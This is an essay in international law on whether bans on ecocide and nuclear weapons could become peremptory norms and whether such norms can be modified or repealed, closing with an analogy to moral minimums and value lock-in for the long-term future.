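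Campaigners have another route that might not require a new peremptory norm. The IUCN and the American branch of the International Law Association want the planned treaty on crimes against humanity to list "environmental destruction" among the acts it covers. The ban on crimes against humanity is already in the Commission's annex. If states accepted the addition as part of that ban, the prohibition of some environmental destruction would become peremptory through reinterpretation. But the rule would be much narrower, because a crime against humanity must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A company that poisons a river to save money would not normally meet that requirement. Rohini Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, praises the proposal's aim but finds that its basis in the Rome Statute creates structural obstacles of this kind.

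### The 2025 climate opinion and the vote on it

The International Court of Justice provided a firmer basis for a general rule in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that customary law requires every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system and the rest of the environment. A government can breach this duty by failing to control emissions, including by licensing or subsidizing fossil fuel production. The duty also binds states outside the climate treaties, which matters because the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

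If states must take care to prevent significant harm, then a state that knowingly causes severe and lasting harm must also be in breach, at least when the harm crosses a border or reaches the atmosphere or the high seas. Much of what campaigners call ecocide is therefore probably already illegal between states. The law is less clear when a government destroys a lake or forest that lies entirely within its own territory.

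The judges did not call this duty peremptory, and it would be hard to treat it that way. Due diligence requires a proper effort, and governments constantly bargain over what counts as one. Under the Paris Agreement, each party sets its own target for cutting emissions, though the Court held that this discretion has limits. If no treaty could qualify the duty, a lawyer could challenge any climate agreement that let poorer countries emit for longer.

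In May 2026 the General Assembly backed the World Court's climate opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. In the resolution, which Vanuatu and several other countries drafted, the Assembly called on states to take all possible steps to avoid significant damage to the climate.

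A vote of 141 to 8 might well satisfy the Commission's demand for a very large majority, and it is strong evidence that states accept the duty as law. But the opinion they endorsed did not claim that the duty was peremptory, and the three largest oil producers, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia, voted against even this weaker proposition. Opposition to the climate resolution does not always extend to ecocide, however. Stop Ecocide International's *Where Ecocide Law Is Happening* reports that Iran called for an international crime of ecocide in October 2026. The Iranian government was presumably thinking of damage by its enemies, since the United States and Israel had attacked in February.

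The best argument for making the ban on ecocide peremptory is that two governments cannot consent on behalf of the people they harm, many of whom are not yet born. The same argument applies to a slave-trading treaty. Ramcharan, in *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns*, thinks the danger justifies "instant *jus cogens*", which lawyers might derive from General Assembly resolutions such as its declaration of a right to a healthy environment. The idea comes from a 1960s theory that the Assembly's resolutions on outer space had immediately created customary law.

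The 2022 declaration on the environment passed by 161 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. But governments can declare a right without accepting that no treaty may override it, and this, rather than speed, is the main difficulty with Ramcharan's proposal.

Tladi drew the same distinction in 2019, acknowledging that human survival depends on the environment but finding no strong evidence in the many environmental treaties and declarations that states regard these rules as non-derogable. Even Orakhelashvili, who argues that some of the rules are peremptory, accepts that evidence is lacking. The Inter-American Court's 2025 finding of a peremptory ban did not supply that evidence, because a court cannot accept a norm on behalf of states. The ban on ecocide therefore looks like a rule still in formation, which could plausibly become peremptory but has very little claim to that status now.

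### The nuclear weapons opinion of 1996

The legal debate about nuclear weapons is older and more openly divided than the one about ecocide. In 1961 the General Assembly declared their use a crime against humanity, but only 55 states voted for the resolution, with 20 against and 26 abstaining. In 1994 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

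In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges found, by 11 votes to 3, that neither treaties nor custom contained a comprehensive and universal ban. They split 7 to 7 on the most important paragraph, which passed on the president's casting vote. It stated that nuclear use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that the Court could not reach a definite conclusion about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake.

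The tie makes the judges look more divided about nuclear weapons than they were. Three of the seven who voted against the paragraph, Mohamed Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma, did so because they believed nuclear use was always illegal. At least ten of the fourteen judges therefore thought it was generally illegal. The judges disagreed mainly about whether the law makes an exception for a state facing destruction.

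Some governments had argued that the relevant rules of humanitarian law were *jus cogens*. The Court called the fundamental ones "intransgressible" but declined to decide whether they were peremptory. It reasoned that the Assembly had asked whether these rules applied to nuclear weapons, not what rank they had. This reading was defensible, though it also let a divided court avoid another vote.

The Commission's annex now lists the basic rules of humanitarian law as peremptory, which gives opponents of nuclear weapons their best legal argument. Those rules forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. If they are peremptory, an agreement between two allies to destroy an enemy's cities would already be void, whatever weapons they used, even without a separate nuclear norm. But Britain told the Court that a low-yield weapon might hit warships on the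 high seas, or troops in a sparsely populated area, with few civilian casualties. Critics doubt that a nuclear war would stay so limited, but a ban on *all* nuclear use has to cover such strikes too, and the existing peremptory rules may not.

### The 2017 treaty and the states outside it

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It received the votes of 122 countries in 2017 and came into force in January 2021, according to *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (Kawasaki, 2026), a Japanese campaigner's preview of the treaty's first review conference. By September 2026 it had 75 parties and another 25 signatories. *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (Democracy Now!, 2026) gives a total of 101 countries by the start of December.

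In the preamble to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the parties state that any use of nuclear weapons would violate the law of armed conflict. This is a claim about law that binds all states, not only the parties. But the treaty also lets a party withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests". This clause does not disprove a peremptory norm, because withdrawal would not release a state from a norm that existed independently of the treaty. It does suggest that the drafters expected states to put survival first in an emergency, and the International Court of Justice could not decide in 1996 whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

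The review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the participants rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and called on every other state to join. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) adds that they adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

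The conference could agree on deterrence because the governments that practise it had stayed away. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and neither have Japan, South Korea, Australia or the other members of NATO, which rely on American nuclear protection. These 41 states include most of Europe and more than half of the world's population, so it is hard to see how a majority without them could be "representative" in the Commission's sense.

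The nuclear-armed states have also worded their objections to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to stop it from becoming general law. On the day it was adopted in 2017, Britain, France and the United States declared that they would never join and would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in 2018, and India made the same point separately. When Western governments opposed the Apartheid Convention in 1973, they largely conceded that apartheid was illegal. The nuclear-armed states concede much less, since they maintain that they could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence.

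Peremptory rank would stop those states from claiming exemption as persistent objectors, which is why campaigners might want it and why it would be so hard to get. It would also affect existing treaties. Russia has an agreement with Belarus on stationing nuclear weapons there, and the United States keeps bombs in several European countries by arrangement with their governments. A peremptory ban on use would not automatically end agreements about storage, but any part that committed the parties to carry out a nuclear strike would become void under Article 64. Most bans became peremptory after states had abandoned the practice and the treaties that supported it, whereas both are still in use here.

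Nuclear-armed governments sometimes endorse restraint in general terms. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20 (a group of large economies that includes six nuclear-armed states, Russia among them) called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Campaigners can fairly cite this statement, but none of the six gave up its claim to a right of self-defence. China's longstanding promise not to use nuclear weapons first is similarly limited, because it does not rule out using them in response to a nuclear attack.

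### Is non-use a norm or prudence?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If governments held back because they thought the law required it, their restraint would be strong evidence of a customary rule. In 1996, the International Court of Justice could not conclude that they had, because states disagreed about the reason for non-use. Some thought it expressed a legal duty, while others replied that the circumstances for lawful use had not arisen.

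In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald focused on cases where fear of retaliation seems too weak to explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons. It had an enormous nuclear advantage during the Korean War, accepted defeat in Vietnam without using a nuclear bomb, and fought Iraq in 1991 when Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union was unlikely to intervene. Tannenwald concluded that a taboo had developed, meaning a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first was wrong, not just unwise.

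Some of her best evidence comes from officials who resented the taboo. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it constrained them. By 1991 George H. W. Bush and his advisers had privately decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, though they let Iraq think otherwise.

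The same record also shows practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons. American planners worried about the reactions of allies, a wider war with China or the Soviet Union, and a shortage of suitable targets. Colin Powell, the top American general in 1991, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi forces and learned that seriously damaging a single armoured division would take a considerable number of weapons. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), prefers to call non-use a tradition. He argues that leaders keep it up partly to protect their country's reputation and could abandon it more easily than a taboo. Tannenwald does not deny that such reasons mattered, but she argues that they cannot explain the whole pattern. This is persuasive, although moral reluctance is very difficult to separate from fear of a moral backlash.

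Survey experiments have tested how firmly ordinary Americans hold the belief. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed a representative sample of several hundred adults through the polling firm YouGov. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and chose between conventional and nuclear strikes that would kill the same number of civilians. The researchers varied each strike's chance of success.

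Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) used another YouGov sample of several hundred people and a scenario modelled on the end of the war with Japan. In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American ship and the United States had invaded. Respondents chose between continuing a ground war that would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender.

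| Scenario | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| **Syria:** nuclear and conventional strikes both 90% likely to succeed | 19% |
| **Syria:** nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | 39% |
| **Syria:** nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | 51% |
| **Iran:** bomb would kill 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| **Iran:** bomb would kill 2 million civilians | 48% |

In both versions of the Iran scenario, about 59 percent said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear attack. A taboo is supposed to hold even when breaking it would be useful, but these answers varied greatly with how useful the attack would be. Respondents still showed some aversion to nuclear weapons in particular, since about two thirds preferred the bombing when it used conventional weapons and killed 100,000 civilians.

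Later experiments suggest that the wording of the survey affects the answers. *Still Taboo?* (2021), by Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells, found that support for nuclear use fell when people read about what a nuclear explosion does to its victims. *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), by Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, reran the conventional-bombing version and found that respondents were less willing to bomb the city if they first had to think about law and ethics. But *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, extended the earlier work to Britain, France and Israel and found no firm taboo among the public there either.

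Leaders may be more cautious than voters. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War crisis games played by American officials and experts, and found that they were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even when they had reasons to in the game. This finding fits Tannenwald's history better than the surveys do. It is also more relevant to law, because Article 53 depends on what states accept, not on what survey respondents would approve.

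Even a strong taboo among leaders would be only part of what a peremptory ban requires. The officials in Tannenwald's cases mostly talked about morality, opinion and consequences, and much less about a legal prohibition. A government can find nuclear use unthinkable and still insist on its legal right to it, because its threat might deter nobody if it had admitted that carrying it out would be illegal. Governments that want the threat to be credible therefore have a reason not to turn their restraint into law.

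### What would show that either ban had become peremptory

The clearest test of whether the ban on ecocide is peremptory would be an agreement that openly permitted such damage, such as a treaty between two governments to drain an inland sea or dump toxic waste in the deep ocean. If states from every region treated the treaty as void because of the destruction itself, and not because it broke some other treaty, that would resemble their refusal to recognize the Transkei. Without such a case, the General Assembly could repeatedly state by consensus that the ban is peremptory, as it has done for torture. These statements would be much stronger evidence than another dozen national ecocide laws, especially if oil exporters and countries with large forests supported them, since those states would be giving something up.

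More ratifications of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would add little evidence that the ban is becoming peremptory if they all came from states that neither have nuclear weapons nor rely on them. It would mean more if several NATO governments declared that no alliance commitment could make a nuclear strike lawful, even to save a member from defeat, because they would be accepting a limit on agreements they depend on. The International Law Commission does not require unanimity, so the nuclear-armed states would not all have to follow, but the opposition would no longer include nearly a whole region.

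Governments' reactions to a nuclear attack would be evidence of how they regard the ban on nuclear use. If the attacker's own allies condemned the attack as illegal whatever the provocation, and refused to discuss whether it had been necessary, that would strongly suggest that they regarded the ban as absolute. If governments instead argued about whether the attacker's survival had really been at stake, they would be treating the question the International Court of Justice left open in 1996 as decisive.

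## Can a peremptory norm be weakened or repealed?

A peremptory ban on ecocide or the use of nuclear weapons would add to the rules that states cannot set aside by treaty. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also allows a later peremptory norm to modify an existing one, and it does not require the later norm to be stricter. But the rules that protect a peremptory norm seem to prevent a weaker replacement from ever arising.

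### How the old norm blocks its replacement

A treaty containing a weaker rule would conflict with the existing norm from the start, so Article 53 would make it void. Under conclusion 14 of the International Law Commission's 2022 text, a customary rule that conflicts with an existing peremptory norm "does not come into existence". According to the commentary, this is so even if states generally follow the practice and believe it is lawful. Until the norm changes, a state that acts on the weaker rule breaches the existing norm.

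Kleinlein, in *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)*, attributes the difficulty of weakening a peremptory norm to the fact that a new rule must become general law before it can gain peremptory rank. A stricter rule can do this easily because it does not conflict with the existing norm, as with a treaty against all cruel treatment and a ban on torture. A weaker rule would have to remain in force for a time as ordinary law while the old norm still outranked it.

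The Commission's Conclusion 14 is "without prejudice to the possible modification" of a peremptory norm by a later one of the same rank. This wording leaves open the possibility of modification but does not provide a method. The commentary adds that the threshold is "very high", and that states must accept the new practice as law and, "at the same time", as peremptory. Because both steps would happen together, the weaker rule would not first have to exist as ordinary law.

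The Commission cites little authority on how a peremptory norm can be modified. It relies on a 2008 English judgment about Binyam Mohamed, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, which states that treaties and customs of lower rank cannot derogate from a peremptory norm. The judgment is good support for that restriction, but it does not show how a peremptory norm can be modified. The Commission has also changed its view of how modification is most likely to happen. In 1966 it pointed to a general multilateral treaty, and in 2022 to custom. Tladi recalls in his article for the European Society of International Law that some members thought peremptory norms could not be modified at all.

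### A treaty that every state joins

Suppose that after a wave of terrorist attacks, every state ratifies a treaty that lets governments torture terrorism suspects if a judge approves. Torturing anyone else remains forbidden. The parties declare that no group of states may agree to permit more torture than this, and that only a later norm of the same rank can change these rules.

A court that began with the first sentence of Article 53 would find the treaty void, because the ban on torture was peremptory when states concluded the treaty and had no exception for terrorism suspects. Article 44 would not let the court save any part of the treaty. Every government that had tortured a suspect would have breached the ban, even though every state had agreed to allow such torture.

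The court could instead begin with the definition in the second sentence. A peremptory norm is one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as peremptory, and that community has just accepted a narrower ban. On this reading, the narrower ban replaced the old norm when states concluded the treaty, so the treaty did not conflict with any peremptory norm. It would be valid, and torturing a suspect the next morning would be lawful. The 1984 Convention against Torture would not prevent this, because all its parties have also joined the later treaty, which prevails where the two conflict.

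Article 53 does not specify where the court should begin. The second reading is better because, under the first, states could never narrow a peremptory norm by treaty, which is how the Commission expected them to do it in 1966. But the second reading depends on the declaration about rank. If states had only ratified a treaty permitting torture, perhaps with a right to withdraw on a year's notice, they would have accepted the permission as ordinary law, and it would be void.

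Christos Rozakis, whom Kleinlein quotes, called the requirement of equal rank "totally unrealistic". If a large majority of states joins a treaty that contradicts an old norm, it probably means to replace that norm, whatever rank it gives the new one. The requirement is still useful because it makes governments admit openly that they are lowering a minimum legal standard, and few would want to do that for the ban on torture.

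Complete repeal is harder still to fit into Article 53. A narrower ban on torture can be peremptory, because states can accept that no agreement may permit what it forbids. But a permission to torture cannot sensibly be peremptory, because then no two states could validly promise each other not to torture. States that wanted no ban at all would have to end the old norm's peremptory status without replacing the norm.

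### Derogation by some states and modification by all

The second reading relies on the distinction between derogation by a group of states and modification by the community as a whole, which Johnston (2018) defends in *Derogation and the scope of the jus cogens norm*. The terms are not entirely settled. Johnston notes that Jerzy Sztucki treated derogation as a kind of modification, because Article 41 of the Vienna Convention uses "modify" for changes that some parties to a treaty make among themselves. But an agreement that leaves other states under the old rule still differs from one that replaces the rule for everybody.

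Johnston also finds that scholars disagree about what counts as derogation from a peremptory norm. The narrow view counts only contracting out by a limited group of states. The broader view, which Johnston favours, counts any rule that makes forbidden conduct lawful, even an exception open to all states. On this view, a peremptory norm can have limits on what it covers but no exceptions, so states could exempt terrorism suspects from the ban on torture only by accepting a new peremptory norm with a narrower scope.

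The distinction between derogation and modification explains why the final agreement could be valid, but not how states would reach it. Ordinary custom often changes because a few states depart from a rule and others follow. A peremptory norm denies legal effect to those first departures. If forty states had made the torture treaty and the rest had joined over ten years, the treaty would have been void for most of that time. Courts would also have to judge each early case of torture while its legality was in dispute. Orakhelashvili (2012), in *Changing Jus Cogens Through State Practice?*, observes that a question about an individual breach inevitably raises one about attempted legal change.

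The best reply is that a void agreement can still be evidence of what forty governments now want, just as a losing vote is evidence of what the minority wants. If enough other governments come to agree, they can all accept the narrower norm afresh. The original treaty would not become valid retroactively, and anyone tortured in the meantime would still be the victim of a breach.

The ban on the use of force is more complicated because it exists in the UN Charter, in custom and, at least in part, as a peremptory norm. Johnston (2022) argues in *The impact of the coexistence of multiple norms from different sources* that the peremptory norm must change before the others or together with them. Yet the peremptory norm may not be the hardest to change. Johnston argues that a single UN member can prevent the others from reinterpreting the Charter through later agreement or practice, whereas one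 state cannot block a change to a peremptory norm.

### Withdrawing acceptance first

States might avoid the obstacle by no longer regarding the old norm as peremptory before they make a weaker one. In the example, they would first declare that the ban on torture is an ordinary rule. Torture would remain illegal under custom and the 1984 convention, but groups of states could agree on exceptions, and the treaty on terrorism suspects would then be valid.

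Kleinlein reports that Fried van Hoof and Robert Kolb think a norm can end this way, because "modified" in Article 53 need not cover a norm that ceases to exist. Stefan Kadelbach objects that this contradicts the article's clear wording. Van Hoof and Kolb have the stronger argument in one respect. If a norm has its rank because states accept it, it is hard to see what would sustain that rank once nearly all of them stopped accepting it.

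It is unclear how many states would have to withdraw their acceptance for a norm to stop being peremptory. A norm needs a very large and representative majority to become peremptory. If it needs the same majority to stay peremptory, a third of the world's states, or perhaps a single region, could end that status by withdrawing their acceptance. Abolishing a norm would then take far fewer states than narrowing it, which would make the word "only" in Article 53 almost pointless. It would be more sensible to require such a majority for withdrawal too, so that a norm keeps its rank by default, but neither the Vienna Convention nor the Commission's conclusions contain this rule.

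### Could norms only become stricter?

Some people may prefer to avoid the problem by allowing peremptory norms only to become stricter. This fits the moral-recognition account, since people who have learned that slavery is wrong have no reason to plan for a time when they no longer believe it. It also resembles how the law works in practice, because Article 53 and conclusion 14 hinder only new rules that would weaken an existing norm.

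The law contains no such restriction, however. Scheuner reasoned in 1969 that peremptory norms rest on a common conviction formed by history, and so "can also be subject to change or extension". The Commission accepts in its 2022 commentary that the values behind them "are not static". It can also be hard to tell whether a change strengthens or weakens peremptory norms. For example, a right to invade a country to stop genocide would protect people better against genocide but weaken the ban on force.

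A rule that peremptory norms can never be weakened would also preserve mistakes. If states had given peremptory rank to Verdross's 1937 rule against treaties that leave a state defenceless, a treaty on complete disarmament would be void today, and states would have no way to correct the error.

A less restrictive position is that states could legally repeal a norm such as the ban on torture, but that doing so would be immoral. The treaty on terrorism suspects would then be valid law, and officials would have a moral duty not to use it. This describes the law accurately, but the moral duty would not protect a suspect whose interrogators followed the treaty. The position also fits some norms better than others. Kleinlein notes that under the formal definition in Article 53, states could give peremptory rank to a rule with a temporary purpose and no fundamental value, and repealing such a rule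 would not be immoral.

### Can a rule authorize its own amendment?

States might also want to change the rule for modifying peremptory norms, for example to let the General Assembly modify them by a two-thirds vote. They would have to follow the existing rule to replace it.

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought this was logically impossible. His 1969 paper *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* discusses Article 88 of Denmark's constitution, which requires an amendment to pass two successive parliaments, with an election in between, and then a referendum. Denmark might try to use this procedure to replace Article 88 with an article that requires only a vote in parliament.

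Ross objected that a rule cannot meaningfully refer to itself. To know what Article 88 governs, one has to know what Article 88 is, and the explanation never ends. He also thought the argument for the new article's validity failed because its conclusion contradicts a premise, which cannot happen in a valid argument. The argument starts from the premise that the constitution can be changed only by the old procedure and concludes that it can be changed only by the new one.

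Ross knew that countries do amend their amendment clauses. To explain this, he supposed an unwritten higher rule: obey the authority set up by Article 88 until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. That avoids the contradiction but leaves a rule at the top that nobody can legally change.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of Ross's argument in *Self-Referring Laws* (1964). He thought a rule could meaningfully cover itself along with other things, as a law requiring the publication of all laws does. The contradiction also disappears once the rules have dates, because the old procedure applies until the change and the new one afterwards. The same point helps with the torture treaty, since the broader and narrower bans never have to be in force together.

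Peter Suber, an American philosopher, was less sure that dates remove the contradiction. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), he argued that self-amendment can be both paradoxical and lawful, because a law's validity depends on whether people accept it rather than on whether it follows logically from earlier law.

Suber's answer suits international law because Article 53 makes acceptance decisive. Linderfalk's *The Creation of Jus Cogens* (2011) supports a similar conclusion. Critics had called Article 53 circular because its definition of a peremptory norm includes the requirement that only another peremptory norm can modify it. Linderfalk replied that they had wrongly assumed the article explains how peremptory norms are created. In his view, these norms arise through the same processes as ordinary custom. If so, Article 53 probably doesn't fully explain how they lose their rank either.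 Linderfalk's *What Is So Special about Jus Cogens* (2012) questions whether the bans on derogation and on modification by ordinary norms distinguish peremptory norms from other law.

Because peremptory norms rely on acceptance, lawyers would eventually have to treat a weaker norm as law if nearly all states came to accept it, even by some improper route. The restrictions in Article 53 can make such a change slower and more embarrassing, but they cannot stop a community of states determined to make it.

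### Unamendable clauses in constitutions

Some national constitutions go further than Article 53 by prohibiting any amendment to certain principles. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 protects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy, and the country's division into federal states. The Basic Law's drafters remembered that in 1933 the German parliament had used the constitution's amendment procedure to hand its powers to Hitler's government.

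Article 79(3) does not list itself among the provisions it protects. A parliament could therefore try to repeal it first and then abolish democracy, much as states might first remove the torture ban's peremptory status and then permit torture. Most German lawyers reject this approach because it would make the protection worthless. The same reasoning counts against letting a minority of states end a peremptory norm by withdrawing their acceptance.

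Yet under Article 146, the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. In its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, Germany's Constitutional Court left open whether dignity, freedom and equality would limit even the people making that constitution.

Yaniv Roznai explains this arrangement in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). A parliament that amends a constitution uses power delegated by the people, so it must respect the limits they set. The people keep the power to replace the whole constitution, and an unamendable clause does not bind them in the same way. By analogy, Article 53 would limit groups of states that make treaties, but not the international community as a whole.

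The analogy is imperfect because international law gives the people no way to act separately from their governments. The same governments make ordinary treaties and decide which norms are peremptory. If governments are only agents, as Roznai considers parliaments to be, even their unanimous vote might not be enough to legalize torture. Criddle and Fox-Decent would reach a similar result, since they think states hold their powers in trust. But under current law, only acceptance by states counts.

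In practice, an unamendable clause may also be removed without a new constitution. Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a left-wing revolution, protected collective ownership of the main means of production from amendment. In 1989 parliament amended the list of protected principles to remove that one, and the change stood.

### Has any peremptory norm been repealed?

States are not known to have repealed a peremptory norm or openly replaced one with a weaker norm of the same rank. This is only modest evidence that they cannot do so, since they defined the category in 1969 and have had little time to change their minds.

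The freedom of the high seas is probably the closest candidate for a peremptory norm that states have weakened, although it was probably never peremptory. Scheuner thought in 1969 that it could be regarded as a fundamental rule, even though states were increasingly restricting it. In 1982 states adopted a law of the sea convention that gives coastal states control over fishing up to 200 nautical miles from shore, an area that covers more than a third of the ocean. If the freedom was peremptory, they narrowed it by general treaty, which is how the Commission had expected in 1966 that such norms would change. But in 1911 the United States, Britain, Japan and Russia had agreed to stop their nationals hunting fur seals in the North Pacific, and nobody thought that four states were unable to limit the freedom among themselves.

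Tladi, in his article for ESIL, thinks the high threshold for changing a peremptory norm partly explains why the ban on force has not changed, despite persistent calls to widen self-defence or allow humanitarian intervention. In *Grotian moments and peremptory norms of general international law*, Tladi (2021) finds no legal basis for the idea that some events are so significant that they change the law without the usual process, so a sudden shock would not remove the threshold. Kleinlein gives the threshold less weight, because ordinary custom also requires widespread and representative support. The formal difference may be small, but governments can let an ordinary custom fade without announcing that they have abandoned a fundamental value.

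Reinterpretation is a more realistic danger than repeal. Article 53 restricts formal modification but does not directly prevent states from reading a norm more narrowly, as the American lawyers did with torture in 2002. Kleinlein proposes a presumption against change that would cover both modification and reinterpretation. He cites Tom Ruys, who argues that the closer an interpretation comes to open modification, the more evidence of state practice and legal belief it should need.

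The presumption against change would matter most when governments say nothing. Lawyers often count silence as acceptance when they argue that a norm has become peremptory, as Tladi did with self-determination in 2024. If silence counted equally as acceptance of a weaker norm, a few governments could narrow the ban on torture while the rest stayed silent to avoid a quarrel with their allies. Under the presumption, other states would have to accept the narrower definition expressly. Kleinlein acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how such a presumption would operate in practice.

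## Should limits on tolerable values for the long-term future be able to move?

Philosophers who think about the very long-term future also face the question of how hard it should be to weaken a basic prohibition. Some believe that people alive now, or their near descendants, may settle which values guide civilization for thousands of years or more. If groups with rival values divided that future by agreement, they might want a minimum standard that no agreement could breach, much as peremptory norms limit what states can put in a treaty. They would then have to decide whether later generations could change it.

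Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have all written about bargains between moral views, but they don't propose a general minimum or compare one to peremptory norms. The comparison is an analogy made for the sake of argument, and it fails in some important respects.

### Bargains between rival moral views

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer on farms. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each gives up a little for something they value more. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Even opponents can trade this way. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights group and another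 plans to give $1,000 to a gun control group, the gifts would roughly cancel out, and both might prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to outer space in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future. Suppose most people want a future that is good by common-sense standards, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy within reach, each group could get nearly everything it wanted. According to a note in Forethought's collection *Better Futures*, which includes the essay, the groups would mostly be bargaining before anyone had settled space widely, so they would be trading claims to resources that nobody had reached.

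The best reason for having a minimum is that agreement protects only those who take part in it. Ord accepts that a moral trade can make the world worse according to people outside it, but thinks it very unlikely that such harms would outweigh the benefits if people of all views traded. He may be right about the total, but that would not help the victims of a particular bargain. Suppose the group that gets the distant galaxies plans to fill one of them with beings who suffer for its entertainment, and the other group agrees because it cares only about the Milky Way. Like a treaty for the sale of slaves, this bargain would suit both parties and harm those who had no say in it.

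Threats are another reason. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Alice does not care about animals but Bob does, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over resources. If bad outcomes weigh a hundred times as much as good ones, carrying out threats with only 1 percent of all resources could make the whole future worse than nothing. But a ban on threats would be hard to draft. Existing laws on blackmail and duress do not cover every threat of this kind, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that drawing the line objectively may be very difficult.

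A minimum also has drawbacks, because it binds people who disagree with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. They suggest laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs as a possible example. This is a reason to keep the minimum short, especially if mistakes in it would be hard to correct.

### How the first limits could become permanent

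Later generations could repair a badly chosen minimum unless it had become locked in. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman treat a feature of society as locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain. A feature can therefore be locked in even if change is possible, for example when those in power could change their values but are very unlikely to do so.

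MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarizes an argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could keep a constitution in force. A dominant power could write the constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and store copies of that AGI in several places. As later systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it.

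MacAskill describes other ways values could become locked in. Leaders might live indefinitely, or design the next generation to share their values. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them. He also warns that the world might commit itself only to "some minimal moral norms" and that these could gradually lead to much more extensive lock-in. This is a serious concern for anyone who wants a minimum, because institutions that enforced a few norms could later enforce many more.

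These are forecasts, and MacAskill claims only that such events are fairly likely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill mixes up two processes. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid any departure from its values, or competition might gradually favour whichever values spread best. If competition is the danger, a minimum needs a strong enforcer, because groups that ignore it may otherwise outgrow those that respect it, but a strong enough enforcer could become the immortal power.

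### Moral progress and moral regress

Locking in today's values would be less worrying if history reliably led people towards better ones. MacAskill doubts that it does, mainly because of the history of slavery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that economic change did not make abolition inevitable and that slavery might still be legal and widespread if history had gone differently. Wyman-McCarthy notes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that MacAskill relies on Christopher Leslie Brown's history of the abolition movement but puts more weight than Brown does on activists' choices.

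Abolition spread around the world in one connected wave, so historians have no second case to compare, and it is hard to know how much luck it required. But MacAskill points to reversals. Slavery in China rose and fell over many centuries and grew again after the Manchu conquest in the seventeenth century. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War. In an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill imagined that the Nazis had won the war and that people now looked back on their crimes as moral progress. He concluded that nobody should lock in today's Western values.

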